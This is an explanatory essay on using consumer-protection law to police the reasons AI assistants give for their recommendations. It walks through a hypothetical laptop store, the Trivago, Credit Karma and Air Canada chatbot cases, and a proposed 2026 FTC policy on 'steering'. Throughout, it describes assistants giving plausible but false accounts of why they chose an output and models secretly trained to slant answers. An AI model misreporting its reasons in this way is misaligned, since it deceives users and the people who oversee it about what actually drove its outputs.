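# Using deceptive advertising law to regulate the explanations AI systems give for their recommendations

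## Machine explanations and the rules on deceptive advertising

A machine explanation is the reason an AI system gives a user for a recommendation or an answer. AI systems usually give one when they recommend products or loans or answer questions. For example, a chatbot lists the merits of the hotel it picked, and a lender's software lists the facts that counted against an applicant. True explanations can help users catch bad recommendations, but users can seldom check whether an explanation is true, and a false one may be just as persuasive.

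A large body of law covers the reasons sellers give buyers. In the United States the central rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and developed its tests in cases involving mouthwash, headache pills and encyclopedias. Lawyers and regulators disagree about how far those tests can govern the explanations an AI system produces.

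### A laptop and three claims

Suppose a shopper asks an online store's assistant for a laptop costing no more than $900. The assistant recommends one "because it has the longest battery life in your budget". The ranking behind this answer, which the shopper does not see, also depends on the commission each seller pays the store.

The sentence contains three claims. The product claim is that no other laptop at or under $900 runs longer on one charge, which anyone with the laptops can check by timing them. The fit claim is that this laptop suits this shopper, who has $900 to spend and presumably cares about battery life. The process claim, expressed by the word "because", is about how the system chose this laptop over the others.

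The product claim can be true while the process claim is false. Imagine that the ranking adds up points for reviews, battery life and commission, and that two laptops lead the field:

| | Laptop A | Laptop B |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Battery life | 1.5 (15 hours) | 1.3 (13 hours) |
| Commission | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.7 | 10.3 |

The assistant recommends laptop A, citing its battery life, which is in fact the longest. But A would still win, by 9.2 to 9.0, if battery life were removed from the ranking. If the commission were removed instead, B would win by 9.8 to 8.5. The recommendation therefore depended on the commission, and the stated reason made no difference to which laptop won.

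A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, so here it would have to mention the commission. The assistant's sentence is merely plausible, meaning that it sounds as if it names those factors, and a reader cannot tell from the wording that it doesn't.

No one at the store needs to have lied, either. The ranking software may pick laptop A and then send the laptop's specification sheet to a language model, with an instruction to write a sentence in the laptop's favor. The result is a post-hoc explanation, written after the output to justify it. Such an explanation can be faithful, since the model could report what decided the ranking if the store gave it the table of points. But a model that never receives the commission figures cannot include them in its explanation.

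Some models also produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text that comes before the answer and that companies sometimes show to users in full or in summary. A trace is not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its answer, even though it looks more like a record of the decision than an explanation added afterwards does.

### What counts as misleading

The FTC's test for deception comes from the Policy Statement on Deception, an October 1983 letter to Congress in which the FTC (1983) summarized decades of decided cases in three elements. There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. And it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does or decides about a product or service. Two commissioners dissented, but the FTC (2025) still defines deception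 this way in its overview of its powers.

A representation can be express or implied. The FTC's guidance for advertisers gives the example of an imaginary mouthwash. "ABC Mouthwash prevents colds" is an express claim. "ABC Mouthwash kills the germs that cause colds" implies that the product prevents colds, because a consumer could reasonably conclude that it does. The advertiser needs proof for both kinds of claim.

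The claim about the longest battery life is plainly express. The process claim looks express too, since "because" states a cause. The store would probably reply that "because" introduces a reason to buy the laptop, not an account of how the ranking was produced, as when a salesman says "take this one, because it's lighter". English allows both readings, but the store may still be liable, since the FTC holds a seller liable for a false meaning that reasonable consumers take from a claim, even if the claim has another meaning that is true. The sentence may also make an implied claim that nothing the shopper would object to, such as a commission, influenced the choice.

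The agency can often find an implied claim from the advertisement alone. If the meaning is unclear, the agency requires outside evidence, such as consumer testimony, expert opinion or a copy test (a controlled survey of what message people take from an advertisement).

In either case the agency looks for the net impression, the message a reasonable person takes from the presentation as a whole, even if each sentence is literally true. The label on Listerine, a mouthwash, put the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a phrase about colds and sore throats. The Commission found that this placement conveyed a claim that Listerine would prevent, cure or relieve them. A store might show laptop A under a badge reading "Chosen for you", with the battery sentence beneath and a line about commissions in its terms of service. Every word could be accurate, and a shopper could still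 believe that the assistant had considered only her interests. The FTC holds that fine print may not be enough to correct such an impression.

Omissions are harder to challenge as deceptive. Under deception law, an omission is material if it leaves out a fact that consumers need to avoid being misled about something that matters to them. Many useful facts fall outside that definition. The Commission rejected a proposed requirement for nutrition disclosures, reasoning that the need for disclosure depends on the claim in the advertisement. It also dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked craft goods in Alaska because its lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed Alaska Natives had made the goods by hand.

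So a store that lists laptop A first and gives no reason is in a fairly strong position, because the FTC might well need evidence that shoppers expect a ranking free of commissions. But if the store's assistant gives a reason and omits the commission, it has told shoppers only part of why the store chose that laptop. Awkwardly, this makes it riskier under deception law for a company to explain its recommendations than to give no reasons.

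### The reasonable consumer

A practice is deceptive if it is material and misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. A reading can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, but not every misunderstanding counts. In an old example that the 1983 statement repeats, a few misguided people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, and their mistake does not make the name deceptive.

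If a seller targets a particular group, the agency asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. It would judge a claim aimed at terminally ill patients by its effect on those patients, and a drug advertisement for doctors by what doctors know. The laptop sentence might therefore be deceptive in a shop for students but harmless in one for corporate purchasing managers, if the managers all know that sellers pay for position.

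The FTC generally leaves puffery alone, meaning vague or exaggerated praise that the law assumes nobody takes as fact. "Your perfect laptop" would be puffery, but "the longest battery life in your budget" would not, because it is a comparison that can be tested. The boundary depends on context. The Commission refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertising for a television antenna because the phrase reinforced the seller's other exaggerated claims.

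The FTC also does not usually pursue a correctly stated opinion if consumers understand its source and limits. The fit claim is close to an opinion, and a careful store might have its assistant write "we think this one would suit you best". However, the FTC can act against an opinion that the speaker does not honestly hold, or one that misrepresents the speaker's qualifications or the basis of the opinion. The rule about the basis is probably the most useful part of the statement for machine explanations, because a process claim is a claim about the basis of a recommendation. Adding "we think" does not correct a false account of why the assistant recommended a product.

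The rule about honesty fits machine explanations less well, because it is unclear whose belief would count when ranking software chose the recommendation and a language model wrote the explanation.

The FTC generally treats a representation of expert opinion as a representation of fact because consumers are entitled to rely on experts. This further complicates matters for assistants that companies present as experts. Sayyed (2026) classifies the slogan "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He may be right about the slogan alone, but next to a specific recommendation with a specific reason, it could contribute to the net impression that the shopper is getting expert advice.

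### Whether it matters to the choice

A claim is material if it is likely to affect the consumer's choice or conduct. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, reasoning that a business would not pay to say something it thought consumers did not care about. It also presumes materiality for implied claims the seller intended, and for omissions where the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer would need the omitted information to evaluate the product. It usually presumes that information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, efficacy or cost, is material too. The seller can offer evidence to rebut any of these presumptions.

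The battery claim is almost automatically material because it is express and concerns performance. Whether the store's commission is material is more open to argument. If the FTC relies on an implied claim of neutrality that the store did not intend, the presumption of materiality may not apply, and the agency promised special caution in such cases in its 1983 statement. It would then want evidence, perhaps a survey asking shoppers whether they would have chosen differently had they known about the commission.

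The agency would not have to show that laptop B was the better machine, because it takes consumers' preferences as given, whether or not they are objectively justified. By that logic, a shopper's preference for advice that no commission has influenced counts even if laptop A would have served her perfectly well.

In setting its enforcement priorities, the FTC also looks closely before it brings a case about a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate, because a seller who lies about such a product loses repeat customers. A laptop is neither cheap nor frequently bought. Its owner will learn how long the battery lasts, but she will never learn from using it why the assistant picked it, so the market does little to punish a false process claim.

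### Evidence before the claim

Advertisers also have a duty of substantiation, which means they must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The 1983 statement treats this as part of deception. Most objective claims imply that the advertiser has grounds for them, so an advertiser without grounds creates a false impression even if the claim turns out to be true. The level of proof depends on the claim. According to the FTC's guidance, an advertiser needs at least the evidence it says it has, and health or safety claims usually require competent and reliable scientific evidence. The guidance also tells catalog sellers, including those online, to ask manufacturers for proof instead of simply repeating their claims.

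The store needs comparable battery figures for every laptop under $900 before the assistant makes the product claim. To support the process claim, it would also need a record of what drove each recommendation, which few advertisers have ever had to keep. The table of points in the example is such a record, and it contradicts the assistant's explanation. A store whose language model both chooses the laptop and writes the reason may have no such record. If "because" is an objective claim about the system, that store could be in breach simply because it does not know whether the claim is true.

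### No need for intent or a victim

A company can violate Section 5 without intending to deceive. In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, a ruling for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Jones (2026) contrasted Section 5 with the older law of fraud. The FTC need not present evidence of damage or fraudulent intent, but it must still show that a false representation was likely to mislead reasonable customers. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) noted in its comments to the agency that the FTC also need not prove that the claim deceived any particular person. Both points matter for software because a language model's sentence has no human author whose state of mind a court could examine. Evidence of intent still helps the agency. For example, an internal message telling engineers to keep quiet about commissions would support presumptions about both the meaning of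 a claim and its materiality.

The Intuit case also changed where the FTC can bring such claims, at least in the Fifth Circuit. The agency had ordered Intuit to stop advertising its TurboTax software as "free" when most taxpayers did not qualify for the free version. The Fifth Circuit threw out the order because an administrative judge inside the FTC had tried the case, and it held that deceptive advertising claims belong in federal court. The ruling did not change the three elements of deception. It could have a wide reach because a company can seek review of an FTC order wherever it does business, which for a national AI company includes the Fifth Circuit.

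### Unfairness

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, but the test for unfairness is different. In the 1970s the FTC had used its unfairness power against what it saw as violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. The FTC (1980) responded with a narrower test centered on injury to consumers, and Congress wrote those principles into the statute in 1994, according to an account on the FTC's website. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

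Substantial injury usually means financial loss or a risk to health or safety. Emotional harm does not ordinarily count, but a small loss to each of many people can. The agency starts by assuming that consumers can avoid injury by comparing the available options, and it steps in when a seller obstructs this. Its examples range from withholding critical price or performance data to dismantling a customer's furnace and refusing to reassemble it until she agrees to buy. When weighing a practice's benefits, the agency also considers the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

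Deception requires a false belief, but the seller cannot defend the practice by arguing that it does more good than harm, and no separate proof of injury is needed because the FTC treats injury and materiality as the same concept. Unfairness does not require a false belief, so it can reach the silent store that deception law has trouble with. The 1983 statement gives a precedent in home insulation, where the agency required sellers to disclose a standard measure of performance because buyers had no common way to compare products and could not reasonably avoid a bad choice.

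Suppose the assistant gives no reasons, ranks laptops by commission, and leads each of a million shoppers to spend $30 more than they otherwise would. The total of $30 million is surely substantial. The store would argue that commissions pay for a free assistant and that shoppers could have compared the laptops themselves. The second argument is weaker if people use the assistant to avoid making that comparison, but the FTC would have to rebut both.

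### Where opinion divides

People who think existing law is enough start from the explanation's claim about how the system chose its recommendation. They treat "because it has the longest battery life" as a business's statement of fact to a customer, and if it is false, the ordinary test for deceptive advertising applies.

Others want to regulate the hidden aim itself, whatever the assistant says about its reasons. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a proposal published for comment in July, targets steering, which means designing a system to push outputs towards an aim other than the one the user expects. The law firm Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that the proposal relies on the familiar deception standard. Sayyed objects that the agency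 has assumed what consumers expect instead of proving it, and that parts of the proposal may violate the constitutional protection of free speech.

Another objection is that deception law is too narrow. An assistant could choose from ten true and faithful reasons and show each shopper the one most likely to make her buy. Dickinson (2025), in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*, reads the European Union's Digital Services Act as covering some truthful but especially persuasive offers, though he worries that its ban on manipulation is vague.

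Much of this depends on empirical facts. A false explanation is hardly material if explanations do not change what people accept, but the case for regulation is much stronger if they produce overreliance, meaning that people accept a system's output when it is wrong. A process claim is useful to a regulator only if someone can show what drove the output, which is easy with a table of points and may be very hard with a large language model. Letting the store avoid liability by disclosing its commission is fair only if shoppers notice the disclosure and choose differently. People may also come to discount an assistant's reasons as they discount a salesman's, through what researchers call persuasion knowledge, an understanding of how and why others try to persuade them. That would change what a reasonable consumer takes "because" to mean. The usual methods of proof were designed for an advertisement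 that many people saw, whereas an assistant can write a new one for every shopper.

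## The view that existing law already covers false explanations

The argument for relying on existing law is that a store speaks to its customers through the assistant on its website, so a reason the assistant gives for a recommendation is a claim by the store. If the claim is false and matters to shoppers, the store has deceived them. It should not matter that a program wrote the claim, because Section 5 covers unintended false statements. Dickinson makes a similar argument about online deception in general. He traces the duty of honest dealing to fifteenth-century disputes over undelivered wool, and thinks digital scams are new only in how cheaply a seller can reach one more victim.

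Several businesses have already got into legal trouble for giving people a reason to trust a recommendation when it was actually based on something else. An Australian case about hotel prices is the most useful because the court examined the ranking algorithm.

### Trivago's green offer

Trivago runs a website that compares offers from several booking sites for the same hotel. Between December 2016 and September 2019, the Australian version picked one offer per hotel and showed it in large green type, with white space around it and a green "View Deal" button underneath. Three other offers appeared beside it in smaller type, and travelers could find the rest by clicking "More Deals". For part of that time, Trivago promised "the ideal hotel for the best price" in television advertisements.

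Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time a traveler clicked on one of their offers, whether or not the traveler booked. They set the fee by bidding. Trivago left out any offer whose bid fell below a minimum, and used the bids as one factor in choosing which of the remaining offers to show in green.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, sued Trivago in 2018. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia asked first what the display conveyed to an ordinary or reasonable person booking a hotel online, which an American lawyer would call the net impression, and then whether that was true. No sentence beside the green offer called it the best, but he found that its color, size and position would lead travelers to think it was either the cheapest offer for that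 hotel or more attractive than the others in some other way.

The algorithm gave each offer a composite score and picked the offer with the highest. Price and the fee affected the score most. The score did not include free breakfast, free cancellation or other room features, so these could not help a more expensive offer get picked.

Experts for both sides analyzed Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that the algorithm had chosen a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. The difference was often small. The green offer was within 5% of the lowest price in 79.3% of listings, but more than 10% above it in about 11%. When the green offer was not the cheapest, its booking site had bid a higher fee than the cheapest offer's site 95.9% of the time.

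The experts disagreed about how much the fee counted, and the same dispute could arise over almost any automated recommendation. David Parkes, a Harvard professor who testified for Trivago, changed the inputs to the algorithm and measured how the choice of offer changed. He put the relative importance of price at 45.5% to 60.0% and that of the fee at 33.8% to 44.8%. Victor Bajanov, a data analyst who testified for the ACCC, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. He put the fee at 52.9% to 59.2% and price at no more than 1%.

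Parkes explained the gap using the example of apartments in his neighborhood. They all rent for about the same amount because nobody visits an overpriced one, so someone who studied only the listings would conclude that natural light matters more than rent. Similarly, booking sites had to match each other's prices to have any chance, and the fee then determined which one was chosen. Moshinsky held that the two methods addressed different questions and that he did not need to choose between them. Even on the figures from Trivago's expert, the fee was "a very significant factor".

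Trivago also published explanations of its ranking, which makes the case much more relevant to machine explanations. From October 2017, travelers who hovered over an information button could read that Trivago considered "a variety of factors", with compensation from booking sites listed last. The judge called this opaque. Many people would never find it, and those who did would not learn that the booking sites paid Trivago for each click, or how much the payment counted. A year later Trivago linked to a longer page, which again mentioned the payments after several other factors and said that factors besides price made its offers attractive. The judge thought the page played down the fee and might even support the false impression, because it suggested that a more expensive offer had been chosen on its merits. So a company can disclose a payment in its explanation and still mislead people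 about why it recommended something.

The case supports the view less directly than it first appears to. The ACCC asked the court to declare that Trivago chose its green offers primarily by the fee, but the court's declarations do not include this. They state that the green offer was often neither the cheapest nor better in some other respect. The court therefore found a false product claim, and the algorithm was evidence for it. The court also found a false process claim, because Trivago had led travelers to believe that its comparison was impartial, objective and transparent. But that finding relied heavily on the television advertisements, and the judge did not extend it past 2 July 2018, when the advertisements stopped.

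Three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020 (*Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*, 2020). Moshinsky then set the penalty at A$44.7 million (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, 2022). The ACCC had wanted at least A$90 million. Trivago had suggested no more than A$15 million, arguing that with a profit margin of 3.25% it had kept only about A$1.7 million of the extra fees. The judge held that the revenue counted too, because Trivago had spent most of it on advertising that brought in more travelers. He thought the penalty Trivago proposed would look like an acceptable cost of doing business.

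The ACCC published one set of figures for the harm when it announced the penalty, and attributed them to Trivago's admissions. The penalty judgment contains another set.

| | Trivago's admissions, as the ACCC reported them | Penalty judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from clicks on green offers that were not the cheapest | About A$58 million | About A$92 million, which was A$53–58 million more than clicks on the cheapest offers would have earned |
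| Overpayment by travelers | About A$38 million | A$36,985,090, or about A$30 million after cancellations |

The ACCC's figure of A$58 million matches the top of the court's range for the extra revenue, so the regulator seems to have reported the increase as if it were the total. The judge used the lower figures of at least A$53 million in extra fees and about A$30 million in overpayment as benchmarks. The overpayment is an estimate because Trivago had booking data from only some of the sites.

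### "Pre-approved" and "objective"

The closest American cases are settlements. Credit Karma shows people their credit scores and recommends credit cards and loans, drawing on more than 2,500 pieces of data about each person. From February 2018 to April 2021, according to the FTC (2022), it told many of them that they were "pre-approved" for an offer or had "90% odds" of getting it. A person told she is pre-approved will probably think that she can get the card (a fit claim) and that somebody has already checked (a process claim).

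The lender checked her eligibility later, when it reviewed her application. For many of the offers, lenders turned down almost a third of the "pre-approved" people who applied. Applicants lost time, and the lenders' credit checks often lowered their scores. The FTC alleged that when Credit Karma did qualify the claim, it often used smaller, less noticeable text. Some of that text was reassuring, such as a statement that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card.

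Credit Karma had also run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different users and compare what they do. People clicked more often on offers marked "pre-approved" than on offers that described their odds as "excellent". *FTC enters into consent order with Credit Karma* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2022) quotes the allegation that the company therefore knew "pre-approved" conveyed "false certainty". A regulator can use such tests to show that the wording changed what people did, which is close to the definition of "material", and that the company knew it.

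Credit Karma agreed to pay US$3 million, to stop misstating people's chances of approval, and to keep records of its future tests of wording and design. The FTC made the order final in January 2023. The company denied the allegations, and its spokesperson told PYMNTS that they related only to statements it had dropped years earlier (*FTC Launches Claims Process for False Credit Karma 'Preapprovals'*). The FTC sent notices to 497,425 people who might be eligible for a payment. If all had claimed, each would have received about US$6.

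The process claim was more explicit in the FTC's *In the Matter of Shop Tutors, Inc*. Shop Tutors ran LendEDU, a website that ranked student loans, personal loans and credit cards and described its information as "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased". The FTC alleged that it sold companies higher rankings and ratings. The company settled in 2020 for US$350,000, and the FTC barred it and its operators from misrepresenting how objective its rankings were or how compensation influenced any of its content. The wording of the second prohibition would fit the laptop store almost exactly, because an assistant that says "because it has the longest battery life" when it chose the laptop for the sales commission has misrepresented how compensation influenced its content.

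Neither case tested the theory in court, and a company may settle because fighting would cost more than US$350,000. The Fifth Circuit's ruling in the Intuit case may make companies less willing to settle. Still, the FTC commissioners voted 5–0 to bring each complaint, so the idea that a false account of a ranking is deceptive was not controversial among them.

### A chatbot's answer

Unlike Trivago, Credit Karma and LendEDU, which chose their own words, Air Canada argued that its chatbot's words were not its own. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the chatbot on the airline's website wrongly led him to think he could claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims.

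In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the airline denied responsibility for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" in a passage that Low (2024) singles out. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for the information on its website. This reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answers.

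Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, as Thompson (2024) reported in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to establish that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent, and that he had relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The FTC would not have to prove negligence, reliance or loss.

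Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step beyond earlier cases in which companies were held responsible for their pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. He is right that the decision has little authority. But it is hard to see what a more thorough court would have said in the airline's favor, since the tribunal said the airline did not explain why it thought it was not liable.

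Moffatt complained that the airline's chatbot had misstated its policy, which anyone could verify by reading the policy. The equivalent in the laptop example would be a product claim. The tribunal did not have to decide whether a company is responsible for a chatbot's false account of its own reasons, although nothing in the decision suggests that a different rule would apply.

### The European route through omissions

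A regulator in the European Union can often reach the same result without identifying a false statement. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a trader misleads by omission if it leaves out or obscures material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and this is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Dickinson quotes the directive's description of the average consumer as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", which is similar to the FTC's reasonable consumer standard.

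In 2019 EU legislators amended the directive to settle in advance what counts as material in a ranking. A website that lets people search among products from different sellers must now tell them the main parameters that determine the order of the results, and the relative importance of each. The legislators also added to the directive's blacklist of practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect on consumers. A trader may not show search results without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement, or any payment made specifically to get a product a higher ranking. The preamble to the amendment says that such a payment can be indirect, such as a higher commission on each sale.

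Trivago's hover text would probably have broken these rules because it mentioned the payments but not how much they affected the ranking. The laptop store would also have to disclose a commission that raises laptop A's ranking, even if its assistant recommended the laptop without giving a reason. The rules therefore remove the incentive to stay silent that American deception law creates.

But these duties concern rankings in general. According to the same preamble, a trader can publish one general description of its parameters and need not explain each search or disclose its algorithm in detail. A store could therefore post an accurate page stating that reviews, commission and battery life all count, in that order, while its assistant told individual shoppers that it had chosen a laptop for its battery life. To challenge the assistant's statement, a regulator would have to rely on the directive's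 ordinary ban on false or deceptive information, which would put it in much the same position as the FTC. It is also unclear whether naming one laptop in a conversation counts as a ranking, though the definition favors the regulator because it covers the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses.

### Algorithmic UDAP

American lawyers use "UDAP" for the bans on unfair or deceptive acts or practices in Section 5 and similar statutes. In *Algorithmic UDAP*, Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) ask how far these bans can govern automated decisions, mainly in lending. Most of the paper uses simulations to compare the unfairness test with discrimination law. The part on generative AI is a shorter legal argument with no experiment.

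Gillis and colleagues argue that some hallucinations, meaning plausible but unfounded statements by a language model, already meet the definition of deception. Companies now use chatbots to advise on tax, health and insurance, and a reasonable person who relies on a wrong answer may lose money or come to harm. General warnings that the system can make mistakes may not protect the company. They cite *FTC v. FleetCor*, a case about advertisements for savings on fuel, in which a federal district court held that tiny disclaimers did not correct the ads' misleading net impression. The analogy is fair for a warning in gray type at the foot of a chat window. It is less convincing for a prominent warning attached to the answer itself, because the disclaimers in *FleetCor* failed for being in print that nobody could be expected to read.

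For financial products, they also cite the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which bans "abusive" practices as well as unfair and deceptive ones. Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a company to act in her interests. Their examples, a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms and a tax program that invents deductions, involve false statements about the product or the law. The abusive standard may suit false claims about how a recommendation was made even better, because a borrower who asks an assistant which loan to take, and gets the one with the highest commission, has relied on it to act in her interests.

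It is less certain who would enforce existing law. Gillis and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices abusive practices, told its staff to stop investigative work three weeks into the second Trump administration. They look to the states for enforcement instead. Every state has its own UDAP law, most of these laws let consumers sue, and state attorneys general can enforce the Dodd-Frank ban directly. But seven states exempt most lenders and creditors from their UDAP laws, and twenty-one exempt insurance companies, so the laws in those states would not cover many of the businesses whose advice matters most.

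### When nobody chose the words

All of these cases except Moffatt's concern words or designs that people chose and then showed to everyone. Staff at Credit Karma, for example, compared two phrases and kept the more persuasive one. The laptop store's assistant generates its explanations without anyone at the store choosing the wording beforehand.

The store could still be liable, since Section 5 does not require intent. Even in the Trivago case, where people had designed everything, the judge found the conduct intentional only in the sense that it was not accidental, and he left open what Trivago's managers had been thinking. Materiality is a harder question. The FTC presumes that express claims are material because businesses pay to make them, but that reason is weaker when the business has never read the claim. It regains some strength if the store tunes its assistant to increase sales,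 because such tuning, like Credit Karma's tests, favors whatever wording gets people to buy, even if no employee ever learns what the wording is.

It is also harder to establish what an AI assistant claimed. Trivago's display conveyed the same message for every hotel, so the court could settle its meaning once and then look at how often it was untrue. An assistant might tell one shopper that it recommended laptop A for its battery life, tell another that it did so for the reviews, and mention the commission to a third, so both the claim and its truth would vary from user to user. One false sentence was enough for Moffatt because he wanted his own money back, but a regulator that wants to stop a practice needs to show a pattern.

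The regulator could also examine the store's instruction to the model, perhaps "write a sentence in this laptop's favor", and its decision to withhold the commission figures from the model. People made both choices, and both are the same for every shopper. A court can read the instruction as easily as an advertisement. If the instruction makes false reasons likely, the regulator could treat it as the deceptive practice and use the individual sentences as evidence. In its 2026 proposal on steering, the FTC also looks at what lies behind the output.

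This would not work if the store had given honest instructions and complete data, and the model produced a false reason anyway. The regulator would then have to show that the stated reason was not the real one. Trivago's experts had the algorithm's inputs and weights and still disagreed about how much the fee mattered. Nobody has comparable weights for the factors behind a language model's choice of laptop.

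### The maker or the store

Many businesses that use an assistant did not build the model behind it. In all the precedents, responsibility fell on the business that dealt with the customer. Moffatt recovered from the airline. Credit Karma answered for the word "pre-approved" even though the lenders made the decisions that proved it wrong, and Trivago answered for a display it had assembled from other companies' offers. None of these cases decided whether a model's maker could be liable too.

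A model's maker could cite *Google v ACCC* (2013), in which the High Court of Australia held that Google had not itself misled anyone by displaying advertisers' misleading links next to its search results. The advertisers had chosen the words, and Google's software had merely passed them on. The maker might similarly say that the store supplied the instructions and product data. The comparison is weak, because the advertisers wrote their own text, whereas a store never sees most of what its assistant writes.

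In the United States, the FTC can also pursue a company that gives others the means to deceive consumers. This power would be hard to use against the maker of a general-purpose model, but easier to use against a firm that sells stores an assistant designed to hide commissions. When a model's maker offers the assistant directly to the public, as the largest AI companies do, it is also the business making the claim, so there is no need to divide responsibility.

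In other cases it makes sense to start with the store, which knows about the commission and profits from the sale. But a small store may have no way to tell whether the model's stated reasons are true. It could ask its supplier for evidence that those reasons match the model's choices, as a catalog seller asks manufacturers for proof. If the supplier has none, the store can have the assistant describe the laptop without claiming to know why it was picked.

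## The view that hidden aims are deceptive, and the free-speech case against it

A store can stop its assistant from giving reasons and still have it base recommendations on commissions. The shopper then sees a laptop with an accurate description, and a regulator has no false claim to challenge about how the assistant chose it. Under a policy the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026, the store might still be liable because it concealed the assistant's aim.

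In December 2025 President Trump directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency's examples mostly concern chatbots that slant answers toward left-wing ideas, rather than product recommendations. Civil-liberties groups and free-market groups both objected that the government should not decide which answers are slanted. Their argument is strong when the hidden aim is political, but much weaker when the aim is to earn a commission.

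### From marketing to deception

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to give the best output possible within the limits of technology and resources. As evidence, it quotes advertising by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It concludes that consumers reasonably expect a system to pursue the objectives they give it and to aim for true answers. It adds that people rely on those answers, citing a report that users accept them more than 90% of the time without checking.

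The FTC accepts that a system can have several objectives and that people often expect this. Deception becomes likely when a company steers outputs toward an unexpected objective without telling users, which is a material omission. The agency gives the hypothetical example of a developer that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices". The developer's motive makes no difference, so a company could not defend itself by showing that it was trying to obey a state law.

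Because steering is deliberate, the FTC does not count hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology as steering. For example, a model that misread a specification sheet and overstated a laptop's battery life would not be steering. A company could still deceive people, however, by understating how often its system makes mistakes. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) notes that the agency also has no objection to blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

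A company can avoid liability by telling users about the other objective. The FTC would not accept a sentence in the terms of service, and wants disclaimers to be as "persistent and prominent" as the expectations they must correct. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, even a clear notice may fail if the company shows it once and its later marketing obscures it.

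The FTC commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July. By early December 2026 the agency had not issued a final or revised version. Even a final version would not bind companies or courts, since a policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law. The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) cite the Federal Communications Commission's 2008 order against Comcast, which tried to enforce a policy statement on internet access. A federal appeals court threw out the order two years later because the commission had not tied it to any duty that Congress had given it.

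### Colorado's law

The FTC's main example of a state law that might cause steering comes from Colorado. In 2024 the state passed SB 24-205, which required companies to avoid "algorithmic discrimination" when they used AI in important decisions such as hiring and lending. It also required them to assess the risks beforehand and explain afterwards how they reached a decision. In May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with the lighter SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

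Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares Colorado's new AI law with the earlier version. The new law drops the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and confirms that the state's existing discrimination laws apply to automated decisions. Companies must tell people before they use an automated system for an important decision. A person who gets a bad result can request her data, correct it and ask for human review.

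The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". A developer that could be liable for discrimination might change its model's outputs to reduce the risk without users knowing. In the agency's view, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law would preempt (override) it.

Colorado's law, however, does not require anyone to deceive customers. Sayyed points out that a company could adjust its system to comply and tell users it had done so, which by the FTC's own reasoning would prevent any deception. The agency could reply, as Arnold & Porter suggest, that the law makes hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers toward changes that are hard to disclose fully. That would be a reason for Colorado to write a better law, but it does not show that a company cannot obey both Colorado's law and the federal ban on deception.

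Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the agency worded this part carefully. The agency says state law gives way "to the extent" it conflicts with federal regulation, but doesn't say that any state law conflicts. Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised a previous FTC chair, thinks the current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was in an awkward position. As Virginia's solicitor general, Ferguson had called the kind of preemption the proposal relies on "an incoherent doctrine".

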